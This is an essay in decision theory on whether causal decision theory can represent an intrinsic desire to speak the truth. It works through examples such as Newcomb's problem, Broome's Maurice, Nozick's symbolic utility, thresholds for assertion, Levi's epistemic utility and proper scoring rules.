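# Valuing truth-telling for its own sake in causal decision theory

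## What does it mean to value speaking the truth for its own sake?

Decision theory is the study of how a person's beliefs and desires bear on what it is rational for them to choose. Its standard examples involve outcomes that a choice causes, such as winning money or staying dry on a walk. But people also care about what they themselves do, and many seem to care about telling the truth whether or not any good comes of it. This desire poses a problem for causal decision theory, the family of theories that rank options by what they would cause, because a speaker does not obviously cause her words to be true.

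In his 2021 blog post *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that someone asks Frank to affirm or deny L, a theory of the laws of nature that Frank knows to be true. Tim is listening and will believe whatever Frank says. If Frank wants Tim to end up with an accurate belief, his answer is a means to that result. Schwarz then removes Tim from the example and supposes that Frank simply cares about speaking the truth. Frank now wants to give a true answer whatever its consequences, and he would want this just as much if his audience believed nothing he said.

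Philosophers call such a desire intrinsic. *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* (Fehige and Wessels 2019) defines an intrinsic desire as a desire for something for its own sake, not as a means to something else. A person can want the same thing in both ways, which Fehige and Wessels count as two desires. Frank may also worry that he would lose his job over a false answer, and he would still have the intrinsic desire. On their account, a desire that p is fulfilled if p is the case and frustrated if it is not, whatever the person believes about p. In their example, a dying novelist makes a friend promise to get her book published. She wants publication, not a comforting belief in it, so only publication fulfils her desire. Likewise, Frank gets what he wants if what he says is true, even if he never finds out.

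### Four things a truthful speaker might want

"Frank values honesty" could mean at least four things. Frank might want to say only what is true, to say what he believes, to avoid leaving his hearer with a false belief, or to be thought honest. In ordinary life the same answer usually satisfies all four desires, so it takes slightly odd cases to distinguish them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall" to show that a statement can be true but insincere. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner whom the Fascists have sentenced to death in the Spanish Civil War, wants to mislead the guards who are asking where his comrade Ramon Gris is. He thinks Gris is with his cousins, so he tells them that Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him and let Ibbieta go. More commonly, a statement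 is sincere but false, as when George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction and mistakenly believes it.

On the traditional definition, a liar makes a statement that he believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it. Whether the statement is actually true does not matter, so Ibbieta lied and George did not. Someone who wants only to avoid lying therefore wants something closer to sincerity than to truth. The difference is hard for the speaker to notice, since anyone who believes p also expects to speak truly by saying p. It becomes clear when the speaker is mistaken, as George was. If he wanted to speak truly, he failed.

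A true and sincere statement can still be an attempt to deceive the hearer. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, and she knows it, but she also had a date with him the night before and is trying to deceive John with her answer.

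Augustine's *On Lying* gives two even sharper examples of how a speaker can leave a hearer with a true belief by speaking falsely, or a false belief by speaking truly. In the first, a man knows there are robbers on a certain road and fears for a traveller who distrusts him. He tells the traveller that the road has no robbers, so that the traveller will take him for a liar and stay off it. His statement is false and insincere, but he means it to leave the traveller with a true belief. In the second, a man truthfully tells a distrustful traveller that there are robbers on the road, hoping that the traveller will disbelieve him and walk into them. Augustine asks which man lied and concludes that the answer depends on how one defines a lie.

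Fehige and Wessels consider how a false belief harms the hearer. They work within a theory on which a person's welfare consists in the fulfilment of her intrinsic desires, and they claim that most people, most of the time, want for its own sake not to be wrong about most things. Besides the familiar harm that occurs when the hearer acts on a false belief and the action fails, they think there is a harm that doesn't depend on the belief's effects. If Mary wants not to be mistaken about some matter and she is mistaken, her false belief is one half of a frustrated desire, and her wish not to be mistaken is the other. The belief is therefore part of the harm as well as a cause of harm. The same holds if she wants a true belief on the matter, since holding a false one rules that out.

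Fehige and Wessels answer two objections. The first is that their argument proves too much, because by the same reasoning childlessness would be part of a harm to anyone who wants children. They readily accept this. The second is that the argument covers only hearers who have the desire. They largely accept this too, but they sketch an argument that nobody could lack it. Suppose that believing there is a frog consists in having some inner indicator that tends to go with frogs, and that a desire is just a tendency. Then anyone who falsely believes there is a frog has a tendency, and so a desire, not to believe it falsely. Fehige and Wessels call these accounts of belief and desire crude and do not defend the argument. Their main claim requires only that the desire is common, so it does not depend on this argument.

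Their distinction between causing a harm and being part of one is useful for Frank's case. Frank's words cause a belief in Tim, and that belief, if it is false and Tim minds being wrong, is part of a harm to Tim. So a speaker who wants to spare his hearers false beliefs cares about something his words cause. The desire to speak truly doesn't involve this causal link, because Frank's saying L and L's being true together constitute his speaking truly.

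Fehige and Wessels also worry that duties to truth that are not based on anyone's welfare risk turning truth into a fetish. That worry does not apply to Frank, because nobody needs to claim that he has a duty. He has a desire, and the issue is how a theory of rational choice should treat it.

Wanting to be thought honest is also different from valuing truth-telling for its own sake. In *Lying to appear honest* (2020), Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso ran a game of chance with money prizes in which participants learned in private how often they had won. Those who had won a very large number of times lied by reporting fewer wins, giving up money to avoid looking like liars. Lawyers and university students, presented with realistic scenarios, also said they would under-report extremely favourable results for this reason. Further studies found that the fear was justified, since other people do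 suspect over-reporting in such cases. A player who cared only about speaking truly would have reported every win and accepted the suspicion.

Tim's belief about L and his opinion of Frank are states of Tim's mind, which Frank's words may or may not produce. If Tim is out of earshot, Frank's answer changes neither. But Frank speaks truly if he says L and L is true. Saying L is the act itself, and L was already true, so neither condition depends on how Tim responds. The encyclopedia makes the parallel point that a lie is still a lie when the hearer disbelieves it, because lying does not require producing any particular response.

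Schwarz takes it as plain that whether Frank speaks the truth is not a causal consequence of anything he says. A causal consequence is something an act brings about, as opposed to something the act merely is, indicates or leaves unchanged. Speaking truly may be an effect of Frank's decision, since the decision causes him to utter a true sentence, but it would still not be an effect of the utterance. Sincerity does not seem to be an effect of speaking either, since it depends on what Frank believed before he spoke.

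### Options, outcomes and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of options, states, and outcomes. An option is something the agent can do, a state is a matter outside her control that affects how things turn out, and an outcome is a description of everything she cares about in a possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats all three as sets of possibilities. A possible world is a possibility specified in every detail, so the outcome "wet" is the set of worlds in which the agent gets wet, even if those worlds differ in ways that do not matter to her.

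Two numbers go with these. A credence, written Cr, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. A value function, written V, gives a number for how much the agent wants a given possibility to be actual. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella:

| | Rain (Cr = 0.6) | No rain (Cr = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (V = 5) | dry but encumbered (V = 5) |
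| Leave the umbrella | wet (V = 0) | dry and free (V = 10) |

The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the values matter as well as their order. Suppose being encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2, and being dry and free 8. The walker ranks the outcomes as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it has 4, so the walker should leave it. A decision theorist therefore needs to know how much Frank cares about speaking truly compared with the other things he wants, not just that he prefers it to speaking falsely.

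"Value" here means value according to the agent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) stresses. Decision theorists mostly leave aside which desires a person ought to have, so nobody can dismiss Frank's desire for being odd or doing him no good.

In the umbrella case the walker's choice has no bearing on the weather. Often the choice and the state are connected. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, has a student who reasons that if she is going to pass her exam, studying is a waste of fun, and that if she is going to fail, it is a waste of fun too. Her mistake is to hold the probability of passing constant. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. With the values that the chapter assigns, studying then has an expected utility of 0.1 and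 not studying −0.6. The general formula allows for this:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{O} P_A(O)\,V(O)$$

Here $P_A(O)$ is the probability of outcome O on the supposition that the agent takes option A, and the sum is over all outcomes. Decision theorists disagree about what that supposition involves.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case in 1960. An agent faces a transparent box containing £1,000 and a blue box whose contents she cannot see. She may take only the blue box or both boxes. The night before, a demon with an excellent record scanned her brain and predicted her choice. It put £1,000,000 in the blue box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the blue box empty if it predicted that she would take both. The agent knows all this and wants only money.

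| | Blue box holds £1,000,000 | Blue box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks each option by how good the world probably is, given that the agent takes it. In EDT, $P_A(O)$ is the conditional credence in O given A, or Cr(O and A) divided by Cr(A). If the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is right, taking only the blue box has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. Taking both boxes has an expected utility of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so EDT favours taking only the blue box.

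Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks options by what they would cause, holding fixed whatever the agent cannot influence. The money is already either in the blue box or not. If x is the agent's credence that it is there, taking one box has an expected utility of 1,000,000x, and taking both has 1,000,000x + 1,000. Taking both is therefore better by £1,000, whatever x is.

More than fifty years of argument have not settled who is right. People who favour taking one box point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Their opponents reply that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but not because they fly business class. Similarly, the one-boxers who left with a million would have found it in the box whichever way they chose. Opponents add that a friend who had seen inside the blue box would advise taking both, whatever she saw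 there. For causal decision theorists, taking one box gives you good news about the demon's prediction but does not improve your outcome.

Many of them spell out "would bring about" with counterfactuals, which are statements of what would be the case if something else were the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives Robert Stalnaker's truth condition from 1968, on which "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the nearest world in which A holds, meaning roughly the A-world most like the actual one. Suppose a woman chooses the blue box and finds a million in it. In the nearest world in which she takes both boxes, the demon still filled the blue one the night before, so she would have had £1,001,000. But her credence in that outcome, conditional on taking both, was low when she chose, because learning that she was about to take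 both would have been strong evidence that the blue box was empty.

A counterfactual can be true without any causation. If Frank were to answer at noon, he would answer before one o'clock, but answering at noon does not cause him to answer before one. Likewise, ordinarily, if L is true and Frank were to affirm it, he would speak truly. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whose argument the encyclopedia reports, holds that CDT's guiding idea is to favour options that would have good outcomes if the agent took them, and that it is not quite accurate to say the theory favours options with good effects. He proposes calling it counterfactual decision theory instead. J. Dimitri Gallow thinks the new name unnecessary. The two descriptions are equivalent in the cases of umbrellas and boxes of money, but they may well differ in Frank's case. His speaking truly would be part of how things were if he affirmed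 L, but it would not be an effect of his affirming it.

This is less of a problem for an evidential decision theorist, who considers only how good the world probably is by Frank's standards, given that he affirms L, and not what made it good. Two questions remain. Can an expected utility calculation include a desire to speak truly, when the object of that desire is a feature of the act rather than a consequence of it? If so, can causal decision theory also accommodate that desire?

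## Can a utility function count how one acts, or only what follows?

Whether an expected utility calculation can include Frank's desire depends on what the theory assigns utility to, and the two classic frameworks differ on this. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage assigns utility to consequences and treats an act as a way of getting them. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey assigns it to propositions, which can be true or false, so "I lied" can have a utility just as "I got wet" can.

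### Savage's consequences and Jeffrey's propositions

Savage defines an act as a function from states to consequences, meaning that it assigns one consequence to each state. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, gives "wet" if it rains and "dry, with nothing to carry" if it does not. An act has no utility beyond that of its possible consequences, and two acts that give the same consequence in every state count as the same act. Suppose Frank will get a job if he answers a question, whether his answer is true or false. If getting the job is the only consequence counted, then answering truly and answering falsely are the same act.

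Frank could add "gets the job by saying something false" to the list of consequences, and it seems to qualify, since Savage counts anything that may happen to a person as a consequence. But as Easwaran explains in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Savage and Jeffrey both take preferences among acts with uncertain outcomes as fundamental and prove results about agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. Savage's proof requires the agent to have preferences among all the functions from states to consequences, including functions that match nothing she can do. The umbrella example has three consequences and two states, which makes nine functions, and the walker can choose only two of them. One of the other seven gives "wet" when there is no rain, which she can perhaps imagine. But if consequences mention the act, one function gives "affirmed L" if it rains and "denied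 L" if it does not. Frank will make only one statement and can't check the weather, so it is hard to say what he would be preferring if he preferred that function.

Jeffrey's framework avoids this problem because it has no separate category of consequences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz's textbook, likewise argues that the objects of desire are possible states of the world. A certificate of ownership for a cup of tea locked in a safe would not satisfy someone who wants tea, because she wants it to be the case that she drinks tea. On this view, "I drink tea", "my friends are happy" and "I lied" are all the same kind of object.

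The textbook's one substantive rule for such utilities is Jeffrey's axiom. If A and B cannot both be true, and the agent does not rule out both, then

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = V(A)\,Cr(A \mid A \text{ or } B) + V(B)\,Cr(B \mid A \text{ or } B)$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The value of a proposition is an average over the ways in which it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. Suppose a speaker gives "I lied and someone found out" a value of −10 and "I lied and nobody found out" a value of −4, on a scale where 0 marks indifference. If she thinks a lie of hers would have a one in four chance of coming to light, then "I lied" has a value of 0.25 × (−10) + 0.75 × (−4) = −5.5. Some of that is fear of discovery. But if an undiscovered lie would do no other harm that she cares about, the −4 measures how much she minds lying itself.

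In Jeffrey's own theory, an agent should maximize the value of an option calculated this way, which makes the theory a form of evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist can reject that rule and still use V to assign values to propositions. Schwarz imagines an agent who cares only about doing a certain act A, so every world in which she does A has value 1 and every other world has value 0. On any decision theory, the expected utility of doing A should surely be 1, but a theory that counts only causal consequences has difficulty giving that result.

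There are also ordinary reasons to let utility range this widely. Schwarz's textbook describes Emily, who is undecided between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one, and then turns down an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue. If utility attaches only to mugs and money, as economists often assume, no assignment of utilities explains both her indifference and her refusal. If it also attaches to giving up something she owns, her behaviour is coherent. Schwarz uses "utility" for everything that motivates an agent, including cravings, moral commitments and her image of the kind of person she wants to be, so it can also cover a desire to speak truly.

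### Hampton's objection

Jean Hampton doubted that expected utility theory could accommodate motives such as valuing truth-telling for its own sake. *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (1994) distinguishes two accounts of the theory. In the first, which she associates with David Gauthier, the theory implements the idea that reason serves only to find means to our ends. In the second, which she finds suggested in Savage, it is a formal description of reasoning that takes no stand on means and ends. Her later chapter *Expected Utility Theory and Consequentialism* (1998) considers the many experiments in which people violate the theory's axioms. Some of these violations seem so reasonable to her that she blames the theory, whose structure she calls "too consequentialist".

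The economist Mark Machina popularized the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. If each child's getting the treat has a value of 10, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as giving it to Abigail. Changing the numbers does not help, because an average of two values can never exceed the higher of them. So no utility function over who gets the treat can represent her strict preference for tossing the coin, because that preference depends on how the treat is allocated.

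A preference for honesty can have the same structure. Someone may be indifferent between two ways of getting a job as far as the job itself is concerned, but still refuse the one that involves a lie. If outcomes describe only what comes after the act, Hampton's charge is correct and expected utility theory cannot represent this preference.

The obvious reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her", and the first can have a value of 12. Likewise, getting the job honestly can be worth more than getting it by lying. This answers the charge for these cases but raises the opposite worry.

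### Does a theory with richer outcomes forbid anything?

If a theorist can always redescribe the outcomes, then perhaps no pattern of choice could violate the theory. Sugden (1991), in a survey of work on rational choice, makes the related complaint that if an account asks only for choices consistent with some theory or other, the expression "rational-choice theory" is a tautology. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, examines redescription as a way of saving even the most basic requirements, such as transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefer X to Z.

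In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man called Maurice who is choosing a holiday. Offered Rome or mountaineering, Maurice picks Rome, because mountains frighten him. Offered home or Rome, he picks home, because sightseeing bores him. But offered mountaineering or home, he picks mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences form a circle. No numbers can represent them, because Rome would need a higher value than mountaineering, home a higher value than Rome, and mountaineering a higher value than home.

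Now let each outcome include the alternative that Maurice turned down.

| On offer | What Maurice picks | What he turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome instead of mountaineering (V = 1) | mountaineering instead of Rome (V = 0) |
| Home or Rome | home instead of Rome (V = 1) | Rome instead of home (V = 0) |
| Mountaineering or home | mountaineering instead of home (V = 1) | home instead of mountaineering (V = 0) |

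Maurice's preferences no longer form a circle, because there are now six outcomes and each appears in only one row. For the same reason, any choices he made would have satisfied transitivity. Three pairwise choices can turn out in eight ways. Transitivity rules out two of these when the outcomes are the three plain holidays, but none when there are six outcomes.

Amartya Sen accepted the richer descriptions and tried to show that they capture something real. He distinguished a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how the result came about. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he will not rush to take it himself. The culmination outcome is the same in both cases, but the guest's attitude differs because the comprehensive outcomes do. On this view,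 leaving out the process misdescribes what the guest wants. Frank can make the same objection to a calculation that records what happens after he speaks but omits whether he spoke truly.

Sen's distinction explains why a theorist might want richer outcomes, but it gives no rule for when to stop adding detail. Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Otherwise, rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Suppose that cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to dislike staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. Then only "home" needs to be split in two, and the following values fit all his choices: 3 for home instead of Rome, 2 for Rome, 1 for mountaineering, and 0 for home instead of mountaineering. Suppose instead that turning down mountaineering makes no rational difference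 to staying at home. Then Maurice must give both kinds of staying at home the same value, and his preferences are circular again. Broome's rule gives transitivity content again, but applying it requires a judgement about which differences can justify a preference.

That is hard to accept for anyone who thinks, with David Hume, that reason does not tell people what to want. Broome argued in "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993) that without such requirements the Humean is left with almost no constraints on preference. James Dreier is more sympathetic to Hume. In *Rational preference*, he treats decision theory as a theory of practical rationality and says that Humeanism has "very strong attractions". A Humean who defends fine description would count outcomes as different wherever the agent cares about the difference, whether or not she ought to. A theorist can still use the theory to criticize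 her if there is evidence, apart from the choice in question, of what she cares about. If Maurice has never minded looking cowardly, a theorist has no grounds for defending this one choice by saying that he wanted to avoid it.

Broome's rule seems to me too strong to build into a theory of how desires bear on choice, but little in Frank's case depends on it.

Almost anyone would accept that the difference between saying something true and something false can justify a preference, and Frank certainly cares about this difference. His outcomes therefore pass both tests.

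The theory also still rules out many sets of preferences when outcomes include whether the speaker told the truth. Suppose a speaker would rather say something true for nothing than something false for £50, and would rather say something false for £50 than something true for £20. Like most people, she would also rather say something true for £20 than something true for nothing. These preferences form a circle, even though every outcome records whether she spoke truly. Valuing truth does not make them consistent. For that, the outcomes would have to differ in some further way that she cares about. The emptiness objection therefore works against unlimited redescription, but not against adding one feature and using it in the same way in every choice.

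### Consequentializing

Moral philosophers have had a parallel debate about whether every moral theory is ultimately about producing good results. To consequentialize a theory is to rank outcomes so that the theory permits exactly the acts with the best outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people like the idea that one should always do what has the best outcome, but dislike what utilitarianism, the standard version of that idea, tells them to do. Consequentializing appeals to them because a different ranking of outcomes might keep the idea without the implausible verdicts.

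In 1993, Dreier gave the basic method, which is to count any features of an act that matter morally according to a theory as part of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. S. Andrew Schroeder applies this method to lying in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, where an absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, the claim that each agent should assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

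If lying has infinite disvalue, any option with some chance of involving a lie has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the calculation cannot distinguish a one in a million chance of lying from a certainty. Dreier's alternative for absolute bans is a lexical ranking, which compares options first by the forbidden feature and uses other features only to break ties. Frank needs neither infinite disvalue nor a lexical ranking if his desire to speak truly is one desire among others, with a finite strength.

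Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, ask which moral theories can be represented in terms of expected value. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, sets uncertainty aside and asks whether any theories cannot be recast as consequentialist. To make recasting them as easy as he can, he defines the outcome of an act as the entire possible world that would be actual if the agent performed it, which includes the act itself. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that, in every choice, the right acts are those whose worlds rank highest. Brown proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions.

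The condition called agent neutrality requires that the same choices be right for everyone who has the same set of worlds to choose from. A theory on which nobody may violate a right, even to prevent more violations by others, fails this condition. If the choice is between a world in which only I violate a right and a world in which only you do, then under this theory I must choose the second and you must choose the first, so no single ranking of the worlds fits both of us. A rule that each person must avoid her own lies fails for the same reason.

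Brown considers letting each person have her own ranking, which formally means ranking pairs of a world and a person instead of worlds. He objects that many rankings would then fit the theory equally well, because nothing anyone does depends on how my position in one world compares with yours in another. So there would no longer be a single good that everybody ought to maximize.

This is a serious limit for someone who wants a shared standard of goodness, but it doesn't affect Frank. His value function measures how much *he* wants each possibility, so it doesn't have to fit anyone else. He can give a low value to his own false statements and be indifferent to other people's. He may then assign a higher utility to not making a false statement, even if making it would prevent two by other people.

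Another condition rules out moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. Someone who thinks that lying and breaking a promise are both absolutely forbidden may have to do one or the other. On her moral theory, nothing she can do is then right, but a complete ranking of finitely many worlds always has at least one at the top. A utility function could still represent which of the two she would rather do, but not her conviction that both are wrong.

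The remaining condition, dominance, requires that if x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is never right in another choice where x is available. Brown's example of a violation is a relaxed utilitarianism on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being each alternative would produce.

| World | Well-being | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 100 | right | right |
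| w2 | 80 | wrong | right |
| w3 | 120 | right | not available |
| w4 | 60 | not available | wrong |

In the first choice the threshold is 96, which w1 meets and w2 does not. In the second choice w1 is the best available world, so the threshold drops to 80 and w2 becomes right. A single ranking would have to put w1 above w2 to fit the first choice, but rank them equally to fit the second.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, illustrate the same difficulty with Sen's example of a guest choosing a slice of cake. Politeness forbids taking the biggest slice, so a guest offered a big, a medium and a small slice may take the medium or the small one, but a guest offered only the medium and the small may take only the small one. No ranking of the slices yields both verdicts. If we describe the options in so much detail that each occurs in only one choice, as in Maurice's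 table, a ranking always exists. But Dietrich and List regard that ranking as uninformative because it only restates the theory's verdicts.

### Representing a desire and explaining it

Even a successful representation leaves open why the agent acts as she does. Brown's definition concerns only which acts are right, and in giving it he explicitly does not claim that acts are right *because* their outcomes are best. Dietrich and List think this omission matters. If someone asks why x is permissible and y is not, the answer "because x is better" doesn't explain what makes x better. They draw a comparison with science, where two theories can predict the same observations but explain them differently.

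Dietrich and List propose representing a moral theory by a list of the properties that matter in each context and a ranking of sets of those properties. The property that matters to the polite guest is being the biggest slice on offer. They call this a relational property because it depends on both the slice and the context. An option property, such as being vegetarian, depends on the option alone. They call a theory consequentialist if only option properties ever matter in it.

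By this test, whether Frank's desire is consequentialist depends on how one describes his options. If his option is to utter certain words, and the laws of nature belong to the context, then speaking truly is a relational property and his desire is non-consequentialist. If the description of the option already includes that the words are true, then speaking truly is an option property and his desire is consequentialist. Dietrich and List note that some philosophers distinguish an act's causal consequences, which it produces, from its constitutive ones, which it consists in, and they allow for both. Speaking truly is at most a constitutive consequence, and Frank wants the same thing whichever label it gets.

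If a utility function only summarizes someone's preferences, then saying that Frank assigns a high utility to speaking truly only restates that he would affirm L, without explaining why. If V measures how much he wants something, as it does here, it can be part of an explanation, because wanting to speak truly is a reason for him to say what he thinks is true. But V leaves out why people want what they do. Three people may have the same utilities in a given choice, though one refuses to lie because she thinks she has a duty not to, another because she would be ashamed of herself, and a third because she simply wants her words to be true. Schwarz, writing about Dietrich and List's framework, points out that people care about whether taking a biscuit would be polite, so a realistic model has to describe their alternatives in enough detail to include this. The model doesn't have to explain why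 they care.

### Does honesty need symbolic utility?

Robert Nozick thought that one motive deserved a term of its own. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), he observed that acts can stand for things, and that the value of what an act stands for can carry over to the act. A person trying to keep to a principle may feel that breaking it once would stand for breaking it always, even if she knows that one lapse would not cause others. Nozick called this value symbolic utility and proposed that agents should maximize a weighted sum:

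$$DV(A) = W_c\,CEU(A) + W_e\,EEU(A) + W_s\,SU(A)$$

Here CEU and EEU are the expected utilities of act A according to causal and evidential decision theory, SU is its symbolic utility, and the three weights reflect how much force the agent gives to each.

Nozick kept symbolic value as a separate term because it may not follow the expected utility formula, even though "did something that stands for dishonesty" can be part of an outcome like anything else. A one in ten chance of rescuing someone need not have a tenth of the symbolic value of rescuing her. If that is right, decision theory may need the extra term to describe some people who refuse to tell white lies. Their refusal expresses the kind of person they are, and its significance for them is not proportional to any probability.

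Frank's desire is different, because speaking truly is what he wants, not a symbol of it. Symbolic utility would also reward a sincere but false answer, like George's about the weapons, because such an answer still stands for honesty even though it doesn't give Frank what he wants. A symbolic term assigns one number to affirming L, but the value Frank places on affirming L depends on whether L is true.

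## How should a desire to speak the truth enter expected utility?

The value Frank places on a statement depends on whether it is true, so each statement he might make needs two utilities, one if it is true and one if it is false. Suppose someone asks him whether p, he has to answer yes or no, and he cares only about giving a true answer. Let a true answer have utility 1 and a false one utility 0.

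| | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes | 1 | 0 |
| Say no | 0 | 1 |

Suppose also that his answer has no influence on whether p is true. (Some statements are different, such as a prediction of what the speaker will do next.) Then his credence in p is the right weight for the first column, whichever answer he is considering:

$$EU(\text{yes}) = Cr(p), \qquad EU(\text{no}) = 1 - Cr(p)$$

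Saying yes is better exactly when Cr(p) is greater than 1/2. Any other pair of numbers would give the same result, as long as truth gets the higher one.

The strength of the desire starts to matter when something else is at stake. Let a true answer be worth w more than a false one, and suppose someone offers Frank a payment worth g to say no. Leaving the payment aside, saying yes is better by w(2Cr(p) − 1), so he should refuse the money only if this is more than g. If w is 10 and he is 95% confident of p, only a payment worth more than 9 should change his answer. If he is only 55% confident, a payment worth more than 1 is enough. This makes sense for someone who wants his words to be true, because at 55% he thinks yes is only slightly more likely to be true than no.

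### Silence and the threshold for assertion

Most speakers can also say nothing. Let silence be worth 0, a true assertion a gain of b, and a false assertion a loss of c. The expected utility of asserting p is then

$$EU(\text{say } p) = b\,Cr(p) - c\,(1 - Cr(p)) = (b + c)\,Cr(p) - c$$

This is above 0 exactly when

$$Cr(p) > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If b is 1 and c is 9, Frank should assert p only if he is more than 90% confident of it. At 80%, asserting p has an expected utility of 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so he should keep quiet unless speaking brings some other benefit worth more than 1. Similarly, he should deny p only if his confidence in it is below 10%. Between 10% and 90%, he should stay silent. If c is at most b, so that a false assertion is no worse than a true one is good, then asserting or denying p is always at least as good as silence.

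Silence is never the best option in hindsight, because Frank would have done better to assert p if it is true and to deny it if it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes a medical case with the same structure, which Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor can give her patient a drug that will very likely relieve a minor skin complaint without fully curing it. Of two other drugs, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. The first drug is certainly not the best of the three, but she should obviously prescribe it. For the same reason, someone who wants to speak truly may have to choose an option that he knows will not fulfil his desire.

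The value assigned to silence is an assumption that can be wrong. A witness or a teacher, for example, may think it bad to leave a question unanswered. If silence is worth s, Frank should assert p when his credence in it is above (c + s)/(b + c). With b and c as before, this threshold is 0.7 when s is −2 and 0.5 when s is −4. The second is the same as his threshold when he is forced to answer.

A speaker can also pass the threshold by making a weaker claim. "It will rain tomorrow morning" may be too risky, while "it will rain at some point this week" is safe and "it will either rain or not" is certain. If every true statement has the same value, Frank should always choose the least informative one.

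Isaac Levi dealt with this problem in *Gambling with Truth* (1967). His subject was what an inquirer should accept as true, but his method also works for assertions. Suppose a question has n rival answers, exactly one of which is true. The inquirer may accept one answer or a disjunction of several ("sun or cloud"). A disjunction of k answers has an epistemic utility of 1 − qk/n if it is true and −qk/n if it is false, where q (0 < q ≤ 1) measures how willing the inquirer is to risk error for information. Truth is always better than error, since the least informative truth is worth 1 − q, which is at least 0, and every error is worth less than 0. The expected utility of a disjunction is its probability minus qk/n. Each answer it includes adds that answer's probability and subtracts q/n, so the inquirer should include an answer if its probability is above q/n and reject it if its probability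 is below.

Suppose a forecaster's credences are 0.6 for sun, 0.3 for cloud and 0.1 for rain.

| Boldness | "Sun" | "Sun or cloud" | "Sun, cloud or rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | **0.27** | 0.23 | 0 |
| q = 0.6 | 0.40 | **0.50** | 0.40 |
| q = 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.77 | **0.80** |

She should say it will be sunny when q is at its highest setting, and commit herself to nothing when q is at its lowest. The desire for truth alone does not determine q. Someone who cares about truth but not about information has a q close to 0 and will rarely say anything interesting.

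### Stating a probability

Frank may also be able to answer with a number, such as "70%". He can then be right or wrong by degrees. One natural way to represent his desire is to penalize the distance between the number he reports, r, and the truth (1 if p is true, 0 if it is false). Forecasters call such a penalty a scoring rule. In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2019) call a rule proper if a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes.

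A quadratic penalty, which squares the distance, is proper. If x is Frank's credence in p, his expected penalty is

$$x(1 - r)^2 + (1 - x)r^2 = (r - x)^2 + x(1 - x)$$

He has no control over the last term, and the squared term is smallest when r = x. A linear penalty, which uses the distance itself, gives

$$x(1 - r) + (1 - x)r = x + r(1 - 2x)$$

If x is greater than 1/2, the expected penalty falls steadily as r rises, so he should report 1 however unsure he is. The table shows the expected penalties for someone who is 70% confident.

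| Report | Quadratic penalty | Linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

The linear penalty in effect turns the question back into a forced yes or no. Brehmer and Gneiting show that a forecaster who makes her best report under the linear rule scores 0 when she picked the right side and 1 when she did not. So a linear penalty represents a desire for accuracy poorly, even though it seems like the obvious choice.

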